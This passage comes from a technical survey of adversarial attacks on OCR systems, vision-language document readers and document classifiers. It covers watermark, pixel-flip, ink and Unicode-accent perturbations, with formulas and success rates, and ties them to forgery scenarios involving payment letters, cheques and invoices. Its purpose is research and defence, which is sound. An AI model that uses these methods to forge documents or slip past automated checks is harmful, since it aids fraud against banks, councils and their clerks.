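$$g_{i+1} = \mu g_i + \frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'_i), t')}{\|\nabla_x L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'_i), t')\|_1}, \qquad x'_{i+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x_0,\varepsilon}\Big\{x'_i - \alpha\, \Omega \odot \frac{g_{i+1}}{\|g_{i+1}\|_2}\Big\}$$

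until the recogniser outputs the target *t′*. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the mask cancels every change outside the watermark. The rest is the basic iterative method with momentum. Each step follows a running total *g* of the gradients so far, which steadies the search and helps it out of dead ends. (Chen and colleagues print a plus sign before α and apply the clipping to the step alone. A plus sign would drive the output away from the target, so it is presumably a slip.) They also built a second version by applying the same mask to Song and Shmatikov's optimisation.

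Finally, the program can colour the watermark, which makes black text on top of it easier to read. Many OCR systems convert colour to grey with the formula 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and many colours give the same grey. Chen and colleagues fix red at 255 and blue at 0 and solve for green. Their starting grey of 174 becomes orange, with green at about 166. A person sees an orange watermark with slight variations towards red or yellow, while the recogniser receives the same grey values as before.

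### Results on Calamari

Chen and colleagues attacked Calamari-OCR, an open-source line recogniser with convolutional layers, an LSTM layer and CTC. They rendered 1,092 words, 1,479 sentences and 97 paragraphs from film reviews in five fonts, all of which Calamari read correctly before the attack. Their watermark was the word "ecml" in heavy type, tilted by 15 degrees.

In one set of tests, the researchers changed a single letter to make another valid word, for example "short" to "sort" or "here" to "there". In another, they replaced a whole word with a random dictionary word of the same length, such as "amazon" for "tennis". Every attack succeeded. In the single-letter tests, the watermark attack needed on average 60% less perturbation, measured as mean squared change, and 78% fewer steps than the same attack without a watermark. For whole words, the reductions were 56% and 50%.

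Deleting a letter took the least effort. The OCR model tends to output the CTC blank for a blurred letter. Courier was the easiest font to attack because its strokes are thin.

The 60% saving almost certainly leaves out the watermark itself. In a related test, Chen and colleagues report a mean squared change of 0.2 for watermarked images, although the watermark is 81 grey levels darker than the paper. Covering 1% of an image with that watermark would add about 66 to the mean squared change, while the ordinary attack needed only 29.8 for the easiest letter replacements in Arial. Measured from the clean page, the watermarked version has therefore changed much more than a page altered by the ordinary attack. The watermark does make the attack easier, because grey behind a letter reduces its contrast. To turn "parts" into "ports", the perturbation was 55.8 on white, 25.0 with the watermark and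 15.5 on plain grey.

Before any optimisation, a plain watermark cut Calamari's accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% in four of the fonts, and to 6.6% in Courier. Anyone who only wants to spoil the text therefore hardly needs an attack, and a misread watermarked page is weak evidence of one. *FAWA*'s perfect score is still meaningful because the output had to match a chosen string, which a plain watermark would rarely produce by accident. For untargeted harm, *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) supplies the missing comparison between optimised and ordinary watermark strokes in the same place. The optimised strokes caused substantially more errors in its experiments on newer document-understanding models.

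The same procedure can also stop a watermark from causing OCR errors. When Chen and colleagues set the true text as the target, tiny changes inside the watermark brought Calamari's accuracy back to 100% in all five fonts. A company could in principle stamp "URGENT" on its letters this way without making them harder for OCR to read, if it knew which recogniser the recipient used.

The watermark works best when it lies on the word it changes. When Chen and colleagues shifted it about 10 pixels to the right of the target letter, the success rate fell to between 36% and 45% in four fonts and to 83% in Courier, and the attacks needed about 18 times as much perturbation. On a longer page, a single mark placed exactly on the amount might look odd, so in their paragraph example they spread several watermarks, not all of them perturbed, evenly over the text. Calamari read "funniest" as "scariest"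 and "best" as "worst".

Chen and colleagues judged naturalness by eye and by numerical measures of image similarity, but they didn't ask any readers, so their work doesn't show whether the clerk would object. A supplier who designs the letter can probably include a watermark without raising suspicion, since many firms use them. An employee who adds one to an archived scan is more likely to be detected, because the supplier's other letters have no watermark, and neither does the paper original if the council kept it.

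FAWA is still used to test defences, and Kumar and colleagues ran it as their watermark attack in 2025. Binarisation should seriously hinder it, however. With a budget of 51 grey levels, the watermark's pixels stay between about 123 and 225, so a threshold of 128 would turn nearly all of them white and leave the solid black letters black. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Marks that pass for printing defects

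FAWA grew out of a preliminary study on Chinese text, *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (Chen and Xu, 2020). Chen and Xu attacked a CTC recogniser that distinguishes 5,989 characters. They took 158 sentences from the newspaper *People's Daily* and tried to make the recogniser misread one character in each as a similar-looking character with the opposite meaning, so that "drive on the left" came out as "drive on the right".

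They compared several rules for where pixels may change. One allows only darkening, on the grounds that nobody can whiten white paper and that whitening the text makes it fuzzy. Another confines the changes to the edges of the characters, where they look like a fault in printing or scanning. They also fed the altered images to Tesseract, which the attack had not used. The percentages were:

| Where pixels may change | Chosen output, attacked model | Chosen output, Tesseract | Any error, Tesseract |
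|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 92.4 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Inside the watermark | 60.8 | 19.0 | 88.0 |
| Inside the watermark, darkening only | 52.5 | 19.6 | 88.6 |
| Inside a grey watermark already on the page | 55.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Edges of the characters | 87.3 | 19.6 | 83.5 |
| Nowhere (plain watermark) | – | – | 17.1 |

The watermark versions did badly partly because Chen and Xu always put the watermark in the middle of the image, regardless of where the target character was. FAWA fixes this by searching for the right position. The edge version avoids the problem because every character has edges, and it scored only five percentage points below the unrestricted attack. It may also be the better disguise, because a clerk will attribute slightly heavy type to the printer, and there is no extra object on the page to explain.

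The Tesseract figures need some caution because three quite different rules gave exactly 19.6%, or 31 of the 158 sentences. One possible explanation is that Tesseract easily confuses certain pairs of characters, so almost any disturbance makes it misread them. Tesseract's results on the clean images and on images with random noise would settle the matter, but Chen and Xu do not report them.

They also give one example each of the attack causing the recogniser to misread the number on a driving licence and the revenue figures on a page of a listed company's annual report.

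### When pixels can only flip

The attacks so far rely on gradients, which are nearly useless on a binarised page because a pixel can only flip. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, replace the gradient with direct trial. For each pixel *p* they compute a gain:

$$\text{gain}(p) = F(x')_y - F(x' + e_p)_y$$

Here *F*(*x′*)<sub>*y*</sub> is the model's confidence in the correct reading *y*, and *x′* + *e*<sub>*p*</sub> is the same image with pixel *p* flipped. The simplest version of the attack flips the pixel with the largest gain, recomputes the gains, and repeats until the reading changes or the budget runs out. It needs the model's confidence scores but not its parameters. Trying every combination is impractical because there are about 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways to flip 7 pixels in an image of 784.

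The simple version flips very few pixels, but the flips are easy to see because the best pixel may sit alone in a white area. The team's main attack, SCAR, flips only pixels on a boundary between black and white. It needs slightly more flips, but they are much less noticeable because the edge of a scanned letter is ragged anyway. SCAR also saves queries by first trying pixels that had a large gain in the previous step, and their neighbours, because both tend to have a large gain in the next.

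Balkanski and colleagues also prove that no attack of this kind can promise to succeed with a small number of flips against every possible classifier. For images of *d* pixels and *m* classes, there is a linear classifier under which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d \ln m}}{2}$$

flips. For 784 pixels and ten classes that is 166 flips, about a fifth of the image. The proof assigns each class a random pattern of black and white pixels. Long random patterns differ from one another in roughly half their pixels, so an image that matches one class's pattern exactly is a long way from all the others. Error-correcting codes use the same idea.

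That result covers only the most robust image in each class. For an image picked at random, they construct a two-class classifier that checks whether black or white pixels are in the majority and takes at least √*d*/8 flips on average to fool. With 784 pixels the bound is only 3.5 flips, which offers little protection. Neither classifier recognises text, and the proofs don't show how robust a useful OCR model could be.

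The simple version of the attack changed the label of 80% of the images with at most 7 pixel flips out of 784 against a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, and SCAR came close to that. Both attacks reached nearly 100% success within the budget, a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. A rival method, which picks pixels at random and keeps the flips that help, reached about 40%. On handwritten amounts from a Uruguayan bank's cheques, the random method stayed below 20% because it scattered its flips over all the digits.

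Flipping a single pixel was often enough to make Tesseract misread a word, but it took five flips to make it read "idle" as "die". For most pixels in that image, a flip raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct word, so a speck of dirt in a random place would usually do no harm.

### Two amounts on one cheque

A cheque shows its amount in figures and in words. Bank software reads each with a separate model and flags the cheque if the two amounts differ. An attacker therefore has to make both models output the same wrong amount, with enough confidence to avoid a flag.

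Balkanski and colleagues licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks and attacked images of 111 cheques. On 19 of them (17.1%), the model that reads the figures and the model that reads the words both returned the same wrong amount. In one example, both read a cheque for $401 as $701 with at least 80% confidence. The team reports that in 76.5% of the successful attacks, both models had at least 50% confidence in the wrong amount. No whole number of cheques out of 19 gives 76.5%, so that figure must have a different basis or contain an error. In these confident cases, the attack flipped on average about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide.

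The double reading probably made the attack much harder, since attacks on a single digit succeeded nearly every time, though the comparison is inexact because those tests counted any wrong digit as a success. A rate of 17% would still be alarming for payments if it carried over to practice. However, the test covered only the software and used thousands of queries per cheque, so it doesn't show how many altered cheques a bank would have paid.

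A clerk looking at one of these images would hardly notice a dozen flipped pixels along the edges of the handwriting and would still read $401 both times. Anyone who compares the image with the amount the software registered can therefore catch the error without spotting the alteration.

### Uneven ink

Handwriting gives the attacker another natural place to hide. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, change only the ink and leave the paper untouched. They use images of handwritten digits in which 0 means blank paper and 1 means full ink, the reverse of the usual scale for a scan, and limit each pixel's change to a proportion of its own value:

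$$|\Delta x_i| \le \varepsilon\, |x_i|$$

If ε is 10%, a pixel with an ink value of 0.9 may change by up to 0.09, and a faint one at 0.2 by up to 0.02. A blank pixel has a value of 0, so it can't change.

Minimising ε alone turned large areas of black visibly grey, because once the attack has to change one pixel by 10%, changing all the others by 10% doesn't increase ε. Beerens and Higham got better results by minimising the L2 size of the change while still keeping blank pixels blank. The altered digits then look as if someone had written them with a blotchy pen.

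They ran 900 targeted attacks, one for each of the nine wrong answers for each of 100 digits. An attack that could alter the background generally needed a smaller L2 change than the ink attack, but the result was more suspicious because the paper looked dirty.

The restriction also affects which errors are easiest to cause, because the attack can remove ink but can't add any. A 9 that loses the top of its loop looks like one common way of writing 4, and 4 was the easiest wrong answer for 63% of the nines. When the attack could also change the background, the easiest wrong answer was most often 7, for 42% of the nines. On an invoice, this would make some false amounts much easier to produce than others.

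A clerk would probably accept such a digit, since pens do skip, but a forensic examiner might look harder. Beerens and Higham note that experts use line quality and pen control, among other features, to tell one person's handwriting from another's. They did no test with readers, and their images each contain a single digit at 28 by 28 pixels. They list cheques, dates and whole documents as future work. When they attacked the line recogniser TrOCR later in 2023, they went back to an ordinary L2 measure, so their work doesn't show whether changes to the ink alone can make a recogniser misread a word in a line.

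### Stray accents

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, alter the text before it becomes an image. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, includes combining marks, which add an accent to whatever character comes before them, even a letter that never carries one in any language the reader knows. The sender types the document, inserts a few of these marks and prints it. The attack's budget limits how many marks the sender can insert.

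The attack needs no gradients. It starts with 32 random proposals, each a list of marks and positions, and combines them to create new ones. A new proposal replaces an old one if it makes the model perform worse than the old one did. The search stops after ten rounds.

With five accent marks added to a short English sentence, TrOCR's output was on average 12 character edits from the input, compared with almost none without marks. Some of those edits may be harmless. Boucher and colleagues optimised the distance to the marked text, and if the 12 edits were also counted from that text, a recogniser that read every letter correctly but ignored all five marks would still score 5. They report that the distance to the unmarked text also grows with the number of marks, so some of the edits are real misreadings. They give no results for randomly placed marks.

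The effect is clearer on a classifier that detects abusive comments in TrOCR's output. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% to below 50% with two marks and to 31.8% with five.

Boucher and colleagues are the only researchers in this section who tested their attack on readers. They showed marked sentences to 194 people recruited online. Depending on the sentence, between 93.3% and 97.9% of them retyped it correctly, and most of the mistakes were small, such as "tube" for "tub". When they had to decide whether a sentence was abusive, between 80.4% and 99.5% agreed with the reference label. Nearly everyone could read the marked sentences, but the study had no comparison group with unmarked ones, so it can't rule out that the marks made reading harder.

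Boucher and colleagues accept that the marks are visible, but they didn't ask whether the text looked suspicious, and readers can understand a sentence while still noticing something wrong with it. The clerk would surely see a hook under the "t" in "not" and a ring over the "v" in "received". She might blame a broken font and carry on, or she might call the supplier. This disguise seems the most likely of those here to make her stop.

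The attack could still be useful to someone who expects that nobody will read the pages closely. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a party to a lawsuit could add such marks to the paper documents it has to hand over. The other side's lawyers could read every page, but their search for a name or a date would miss the pages where OCR had garbled it. With 50,000 pages to review, they might not realise in time that a few odd accents mattered.

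The marks should also survive scanning better than faint grey noise does, because the printer draws them in solid black and binarisation keeps them. For text that arrives as a file, Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting all combining marks before the program renders it, which removes the attack completely in languages that don't need them. This doesn't help with a paper letter, because a scan contains only the printed shapes and no Unicode codes to delete.

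## Attacks on transformer and vision-language readers

TrOCR, the recogniser that Boucher and colleagues misled with stray accents, contains a language model, unlike Tesseract and Calamari. Its encoder divides the image of a line into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The language model then writes the text from those numbers, one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Vision-language readers such as DeepSeek-OCR work in much the same way but take in a whole page. Both kinds of reader have learned what words tend to follow others, and this affects how attacks on them work and what their errors look like.

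### One token at a time

A CTC recogniser computes all its probabilities from the image before the decoder chooses any characters, so choosing a character at one position doesn't change the probabilities at the others. In a generative reader, each token depends on both the image and the tokens already written, as in the attention recognisers that Xu and colleagues attacked. The reader starts with a marker for the beginning of the text and runs the language model repeatedly, adding the most likely token each time, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

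One wrong token can therefore cause others. Suppose an altered image makes the reader output "no" instead of "not" in the supplier's letter. After "We have no", "record" fits well and "received" fits badly, so the reader may get the next word wrong too, even though that part of the image is unaltered. Changing "not" to "now" is easier for an attacker, because "received" follows "We have now" naturally.

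Generative readers can also write far more text than the page contains. A CTC recogniser can't produce more characters than it has positions, so the 1,200-pixel line in the earlier example can yield at most 400. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language readers with two conventional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on unaltered scans of old Greek and Arabic books. Only the vision-language readers got stuck repeating text, inserted formatting codes or switched to the wrong alphabet. Repetition was rare, affecting 0.1% to 1.5% of the Arabic outputs, depending on the reader.

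### Four attacks on handwriting

In late 2023 Beerens and Higham published what they believed to be the first attacks on TrOCR that make small changes to the pixels. All the attacks are white-box. They tested them on TrOCR's smallest version, which has 62 million parameters (the largest has 558 million), using 1,861 images from the IAM handwriting database, written by 128 people. They didn't test the larger versions, which may be more vulnerable, because smaller models generally resisted attacks better in research they cite.

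A line contains many tokens, and each attack has to handle them all at once. For the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Beerens and Higham add up the tokens' losses and take one step along the sign of the gradient.

DeepFool, an older attack on image classifiers, looks for the shortest step that changes the answer. Write $F^t_k(x)$ for the score that the reader gives token *k* at position *t*. If $\hat k$ is the token it currently chooses and *k* is the runner-up, the step for that position is

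$$r_t = \frac{|F^t_k(x) - F^t_{\hat k}(x)|}{\|w_t\|_2^2}\, w_t, \qquad w_t = \nabla F^t_k(x) - \nabla F^t_{\hat k}(x)$$

The vector $w_t$ points in the direction that closes the gap between the two scores fastest. If the gap is 2 and $w_t$ has length 4, a step of length 0.5 closes it, provided the scores change linearly. The program computes such a step for every token and adds the steps.

The attack based on backward error works only for targeted attacks. It approximates the network as linear near the current image and finds the smallest change that would raise each target token's score to that of the token it must replace. It then applies half of that change, recomputes the linear approximation, and repeats this five times.

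Carlini and Wagner's attack again balances the size of the change against a function that reaches zero when the attack has succeeded. For a target text with tokens $y_t$, that function becomes

$$f(x') = \sum_t \Big(\max_{k \neq y_t} F^t_k(x') - F^t_{y_t}(x')\Big)^{+}$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A token that already matches the target adds nothing to the sum, so the program spends its effort on the tokens that are still wrong. For the untargeted version, the function measures how far each correct token is still ahead of its best rival.

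### What a tiny change does to TrOCR

Beerens and Higham measure the size of a perturbation as ε, its L2 norm divided by the L2 norm of the image. Because brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical change of at most 2.5 grey levels per pixel. They scaled every untargeted perturbation to 100 sizes between 0 and 0.0099.

Within that range, the attacks pushed the average character error rate (CER) above 1. Carlini and Wagner's method raised it most at small perturbation sizes. FGSM overtook it only after the CER had passed 1, and DeepFool was the weakest throughout. Beerens and Higham attribute this order to the methods' different objectives. Carlini and Wagner's objective is met as soon as a token changes, even if the new token shares most of its letters with the old one. FGSM keeps lowering the probability of the correct tokens, which also makes similar tokens less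 likely.

A rate above 1 means that TrOCR added text as well as misreading what was there. In one line, "the Thetans" are "presumably here to" do something. With a perturbation of size 0.001, TrOCR read "Thetans" as "Rhetau" and "are" as "one". At 0.01, the output no longer resembled the line but was still partly coherent. The perturbation was visible only at 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, where TrOCR wrote out part of the alphabet and then repeated "k /" over and over.

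The smallest adversarial changes might not survive rounding to whole grey levels when the image is saved. A change of size 0.001 averages at most a quarter of a level per pixel. Rounding would erase an FGSM change of that size, because FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount. Beerens and Higham do not mention rounding their images, and their backward-error attack omits the condition that keeps pixel values valid. Their results show how sensitive the model is to exact numerical input, but an attacker who has to send a file would need somewhat larger changes.

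### "May now injure"

Beerens wrote out and scanned "A robot may not injure a human being", a line adapted from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, and TrOCR transcribed it correctly. After Beerens added a perturbation that a reader can't see, TrOCR transcribed it as "A robot may now injure a human being", the output the attack had specified. The council employee needs the same substitution, and the sentence again remains grammatical.

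To measure the success rate, a program picked one token at random for each IAM image and tried to replace it with the token that TrOCR ranked tenth at that position. An attack counted as a success only if the whole output matched the target text. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on 25.7% of the images, FGSM on 8.5% and the backward-error attack on 8.4%. The comparison favoured the two weaker methods, which counted as successful if any of up to 130 perturbation sizes worked, while Carlini and Wagner's had one attempt, at a size set by the method.

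TrOCR isn't necessarily safer than Tesseract, even though a quarter is far below the 93% that Song and Shmatikov reached with antonyms on Tesseract. The handwriting is harder to read than clean type, and the tenth-ranked token may not make sense in the sentence, whereas Song and Shmatikov chose words that looked alike. A word such as "now" probably ranks much higher than tenth after "may". But an attacker who wants a particular name or number may need a token ranked far below tenth, which Beerens and Higham did not test.

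The successful perturbations were also fragile, and stopped working when Beerens and Higham scaled them up or down. Their size was about 0.003, less than one grey level, and printing and scanning a page changes its brightness by much more than that.

### Wrong answers about an invoice

Some models answer questions about a document, such as the total and date on an invoice, directly from the page image, without producing a transcript that anyone could check. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, Donut (176 million parameters) and Pix2Struct (282 million parameters), in *Counterfeit Answers*.

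Donut receives the question as text, while Pix2Struct draws it across the top of the page image. The attacker can't alter that strip because the model adds it after the document arrives, so the attack program has to exclude the strip when it computes the changes.

Pintore and colleagues consider three aims: a chosen answer to one question, chosen answers to several questions about the same page, and simply a wrong answer. For the first, with question *q* and chosen answer $y^\star$, the attack solves

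$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, q,\, y^\star\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here φ stands for the model's preprocessing, such as resizing. For several questions, the attack adds up the losses. When any wrong answer will do, it raises the loss of the correct answer. The program uses projected gradient descent (PGD) and rounds the image to whole grey levels after every step. Pintore and colleagues then saved each altered page as a file and tested it on a fresh, unmodified copy of the model, so their results are not in doubt over rounding, as those of the TrOCR experiments are.

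The ordinary training loss stopped improving before Donut gave the attacker's chosen answer. Pintore and colleagues replaced it with the average score gap between the highest-scoring token and the target token, counting only positions where the target did not yet have the highest score. Beerens and Higham used almost the same function on TrOCR, where it helps for the same reason.

The test set consisted of 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each. One version of the attack could change the whole page, and the other only a square in the bottom right corner. The square's sides were 15% of the length of the page's shorter edge, or about 3 centimetres on an A4 sheet.

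| Model | Where pixels may change | Largest change, grey levels | Steps | Chosen answer to one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Whole page | 8 | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | Corner square | 96 | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Donut | Whole page | 32 | 100 | Just under 80% |
| Donut | Corner square | 96 | 100 | Under 20% |

The corner square has no equivalent in the attacks on Tesseract and Calamari, because those programs process each line separately and a mark in the corner can't affect a line higher up. Pix2Struct computes every token of its answer from the whole page, so the attacker can leave the printed total untouched and put the changes where a logo or stamp might go. A change of 96 grey levels is visible, however, and Pintore and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the square looked odd.

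Controlling several answers at once was much harder. The success rate against Donut was already close to zero with two questions, while the rate against Pix2Struct fell more gradually as questions were added. The attacks mostly left answers to other questions on the same page unchanged, which suits a forger who wants to change one answer without drawing attention.

Results for attacks that only aim to produce a wrong answer are harder to interpret. On a single question, one step of the attack achieved a high success rate. If that step started from the unaltered page, it changed no pixel of the full-page version by more than 2 grey levels. But Pintore and colleagues count any answer that differs from the correct one as a success, even if it differs by a single character, and both models already did badly on these invoices. Their answers had an average similarity to the correct ones of 51%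 for Pix2Struct and 41% for Donut. The share of exactly correct answers can't be higher than that, so at least about half of the answers would have counted as successes without any attack, unless the team removed such cases first. It is also unclear which answers they compared when they reported little damage to other answers.

Ordinary mistakes can't explain the targeted results in this way, but the targeted attacks only aimed for answers from a fixed list: "No Answer", "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you". Tests with one question always aimed for "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues write that the method extends to any text, including false amounts. That is plausible given how the attack works, but they report no test with amounts.

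The attacker also needs the model's parameters, its preprocessing and the exact question. An automated system may well ask the same question about every invoice, which would make the last requirement easier to meet. The attack did not carry over to questions that the program had not used to compute the changes. Pintore and colleagues leave tests on unknown models and multi-page documents to future work.

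### Correcting what is on the page

Generative readers also change text when nobody has computed an attack. If "prbolem" is printed on a page, the reader may write "problem". Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon measured this tendency in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), using 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took ordinary web text, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered the result as a clean page. Some words had their inner letters shuffled ("sdanartd" for "standard"), some had letters replaced with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and some became random letters ("xkpmewqi"). The altered text is fully legible, so a faithful reader should copy it as printed.

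The team tested 15 systems and measured how far the word error rate, which counts wrong words instead of wrong characters, rose above its level on the unaltered pages. On the English pages, the rate rose by at most 0.7 percentage points for the two conventional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, and by 0.1 to 3.4 points for vision-language readers built for OCR. Most general-purpose models stayed within about the same range, but InternVL3.5-4B reached 6.9 points. The rise for Gemini-3-Flash, another general-purpose model, was at most 0.2 points, so a strong language model evidently doesn't have to rewrite what it reads.

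Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on shuffled words by type. Restoring the original word accounted for 59% of olmOCR's errors and 31% of Qwen3-VL-4B's, but none of Tesseract's or docTR's. They describe these figures as shares of all altered words, but their table leaves out the words that the readers copied correctly. Since olmOCR got 4.8% of the shuffled words wrong, it restored about 3% of all shuffled words. InternVL had the highest rate, at nearly 5%. The readers copied the great majority of shuffled words on these pages as printed.

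When Lee and colleagues shuffled some of the words on a page, most of Qwen3-VL-4B's extra errors were in the words they had left alone. The model misread 2.9% of those words, compared with 0.4% of the words on clean pages. An average English page had 599 words, about 44 of them shuffled. At these rates, the model would misread about 2 of the shuffled words and about 16 of the untouched ones, compared with 2 or 3 words on a clean page. One possible cause is that an error in the text the model has already written leads to more errors. Checking only the altered words would miss most of the extra errors.

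Lee and colleagues tested which altered words a reader restores to the original by highlighting one word on each of 500 pages and asking Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the shuffled words and 6.0% of those with similar-looking letters, but none of the random strings, which have no obvious original. Among shuffled words, it restored 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none with eight or more. The team did not alter any word shorter than four letters, so the test did not directly measure how the model reads "not" and "now".

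Some wrong answers came from elsewhere on the page. The model read an altered "coverage" as "robocalls" in an article about robocalls, and an altered "Leonardo" as "innovation" in one about innovation. For each word, it gave the same wrong answer under all three kinds of alteration, so a partial reading of the letters can't explain these errors.

Lee and colleagues also found that some layers of the model gave the altered word more weight than they had given the original, so the rewriting was not caused by the model ignoring that part of the image. Of 20 shuffled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter whose final-layer values had moved least from those for the original word. They conclude that rewriting depends on how far the alteration moves these values. This may explain less than it seems to, because the final layer determines the model's next token. If the model is about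 to write the original word, its values there will naturally resemble those for that word.

Instructing a model to copy everything exactly, without corrections, helped only partly. Shuffling the words on a page raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 2.0 points without the instruction and by 1.1 points with it, but the instruction also raised the error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

### DeepSeek-OCR on random letters

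Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, gave DeepSeek-OCR a harder test. They rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images and measured precision as they progressively removed what makes language predictable. DeepSeek-OCR can compress a page into different numbers of vision tokens, and the team used its Tiny (64 tokens), Small (100) and Base (256) modes.

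The first test replaced key words with absurd ones of similar shape, such as "breadboxed" for "published". DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88.0% to 76.8% in Tiny mode, but only from 97.9% to 97.3% in Base mode. Swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered precision by 9.9 points in Tiny mode and 4.2 in Base. The model restored "ayreadl" to "already", but it also produced ordinary English words that were not on the page, reading "Squeaker" as "Square" and a shuffled "repeated" as "expected".

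Finally, the team replaced all the text with random strings of 2 to 10 letters in mixed upper and lower case. They gave the same pages to other readers, including PaddleOCR-v5, which finds the lines of text first and then recognises them in a separate step. The average precision in per cent was:

| System | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4 | 80.0 |
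| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0 | 19.8 |

PaddleOCR-v5 had the second-lowest score in the table on ordinary text and the highest on random letters. It has about 70 million parameters, a thousandth as many as the largest Qwen model. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from guessing likely text rather than recognising what is printed.

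The comparison with PaddleOCR-v5 shows that the random pages were legible, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek-OCR overrode letters it had recognised. Random letters carry much more information than English, in which a reader can predict many letters from their neighbours. Sixty-four vision tokens may be enough for a page of English but far too few for a page of random letters, in which case the details were lost before the language model generated any text. The small loss on absurd words in Base mode, which uses more vision tokens, supports this explanation. An office that uses such a reader can therefore reduce the guessing by choosing a less compressed mode, though DeepSeek-OCR still lost 36 points on random letters in Base mode.

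Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to distinguish guessing from misreading. In their test with altered characters, error rates rose by 11 to 42 points for the vision-language readers and by 3 to 6 for Tesseract and Kraken. They then compared the probability of each token with and without the image. When olmOCR replaced a whole word in the Greek books, the wrong word tended to be likely even without the image, which suggests a guess. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words depended heavily on the image, which suggests misreading.

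A whole page of random letters is artificial, but most business documents contain some text like it. Lee and colleagues had several systems extract ten-character product codes from 150 real documents. Conventional or specialised OCR followed by a large language model had a median score of 93.5% on a measure that combines missed and false codes, compared with 68.6% for readers that worked directly from the image. The comparison was uneven because a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked out the codes in the first group, while small models did the whole job in the second. Still, a reader's losses on random strings in the earlier test predicted its performance here well.

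### Help with noise, cover for tampering

Knowledge of language helps with accidental damage. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 OCR models on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned from microfilm in pure black and white and full of specks and scanning faults. The best vision-language reader, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best conventional program, and 11.9% for Tesseract. However, Qwen's average CER was 11.2%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.2%, because Qwen occasionally failed badly on a page. Some vision-language readers skipped large parts of the text or got stuck in a loop.

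Context may also help against deliberate noise, though the evidence is weaker. Salaun and colleagues found that the vision-language reader GOT-OCR made many errors on altered images of single lines but almost none on the full pages, and they attribute the difference to the surrounding text. Resizing the full page may also have blurred the changes, so context isn't necessarily the reason.

Language knowledge gave no reliable protection against an attacker who knows the model. TrOCR contains a language model, but changes of one or two grey levels were still enough to replace its output with unrelated words. The attack computes its changes through the whole reader, including the language model, so it can exploit the language model's expectations as well as overcome them. Those expectations make it somewhat harder to force text that makes no sense in its sentence, but they hardly hinder a plausible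 target such as "We have now received your payment".

The same knowledge makes errors harder to find, because a generative reader's mistakes are more likely to be real words than strings such as "9raphic". On the Uruguayan pages, Gardella and colleagues found invented passages and replaced words that changed the meaning but barely affected the error rate, and they consider wrong names especially harmful. They had instructed the readers to preserve the original spelling, but Qwen corrected the misspelt "avejas" (bees) and copied "permamentes", which was also misspelt. A user therefore can't assume from one preserved misspelling that the reader preserved the others.

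Silent correction can also remove evidence that was already on the page. A slightly wrong supplier name might reveal that an invoice is forged. If the reader corrects the name, an automatic comparison with the list of known suppliers will find nothing wrong, although a clerk looking at the paper might. None of these experiments tested forged invoices. In Lee and colleagues' full-page test, readers restored fewer than 5% of the shuffled words, so a forger couldn't rely on the correction, but it could still hide a forgery from an auditor.

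A reader's corrections sometimes undo an attack. If a reader drops the stray accents that Boucher and colleagues add to English text, it recovers the plain English, because the accented text has only one sensible reading. This doesn't work for amounts and account numbers, since an invoice for 7,400 euros is as plausible as one for 1,400.

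## Misfiling: attacks on document-image classifiers

If the council's software files the supplier's letter under advertisements, the accounts office may never see it, even if the OCR program transcribed every word correctly. When Fronteau and colleagues published their experiments in 2023, they knew of no earlier study of adversarial attacks on document-image classifiers.

The study tested attacks on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the smaller EfficientNetB0, using 1,000 pages drawn at random from the RVL-CDIP test set, with 54 to 68 pages from each of its 16 classes. Both networks were pretrained on photographs and then trained on RVL-CDIP. Before any attack, EfficientNetB0 classified 90.8% of the pages correctly and ResNet50 89.0%.

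All the attacks were untargeted, so a letter misfiled as a memo counted as a success, even though in many offices the same clerk handles both. A loan applicant who wants one type of document to pass as another needs a targeted attack, which Fronteau and colleagues did not test.

### Nine attacks on a thousand pages

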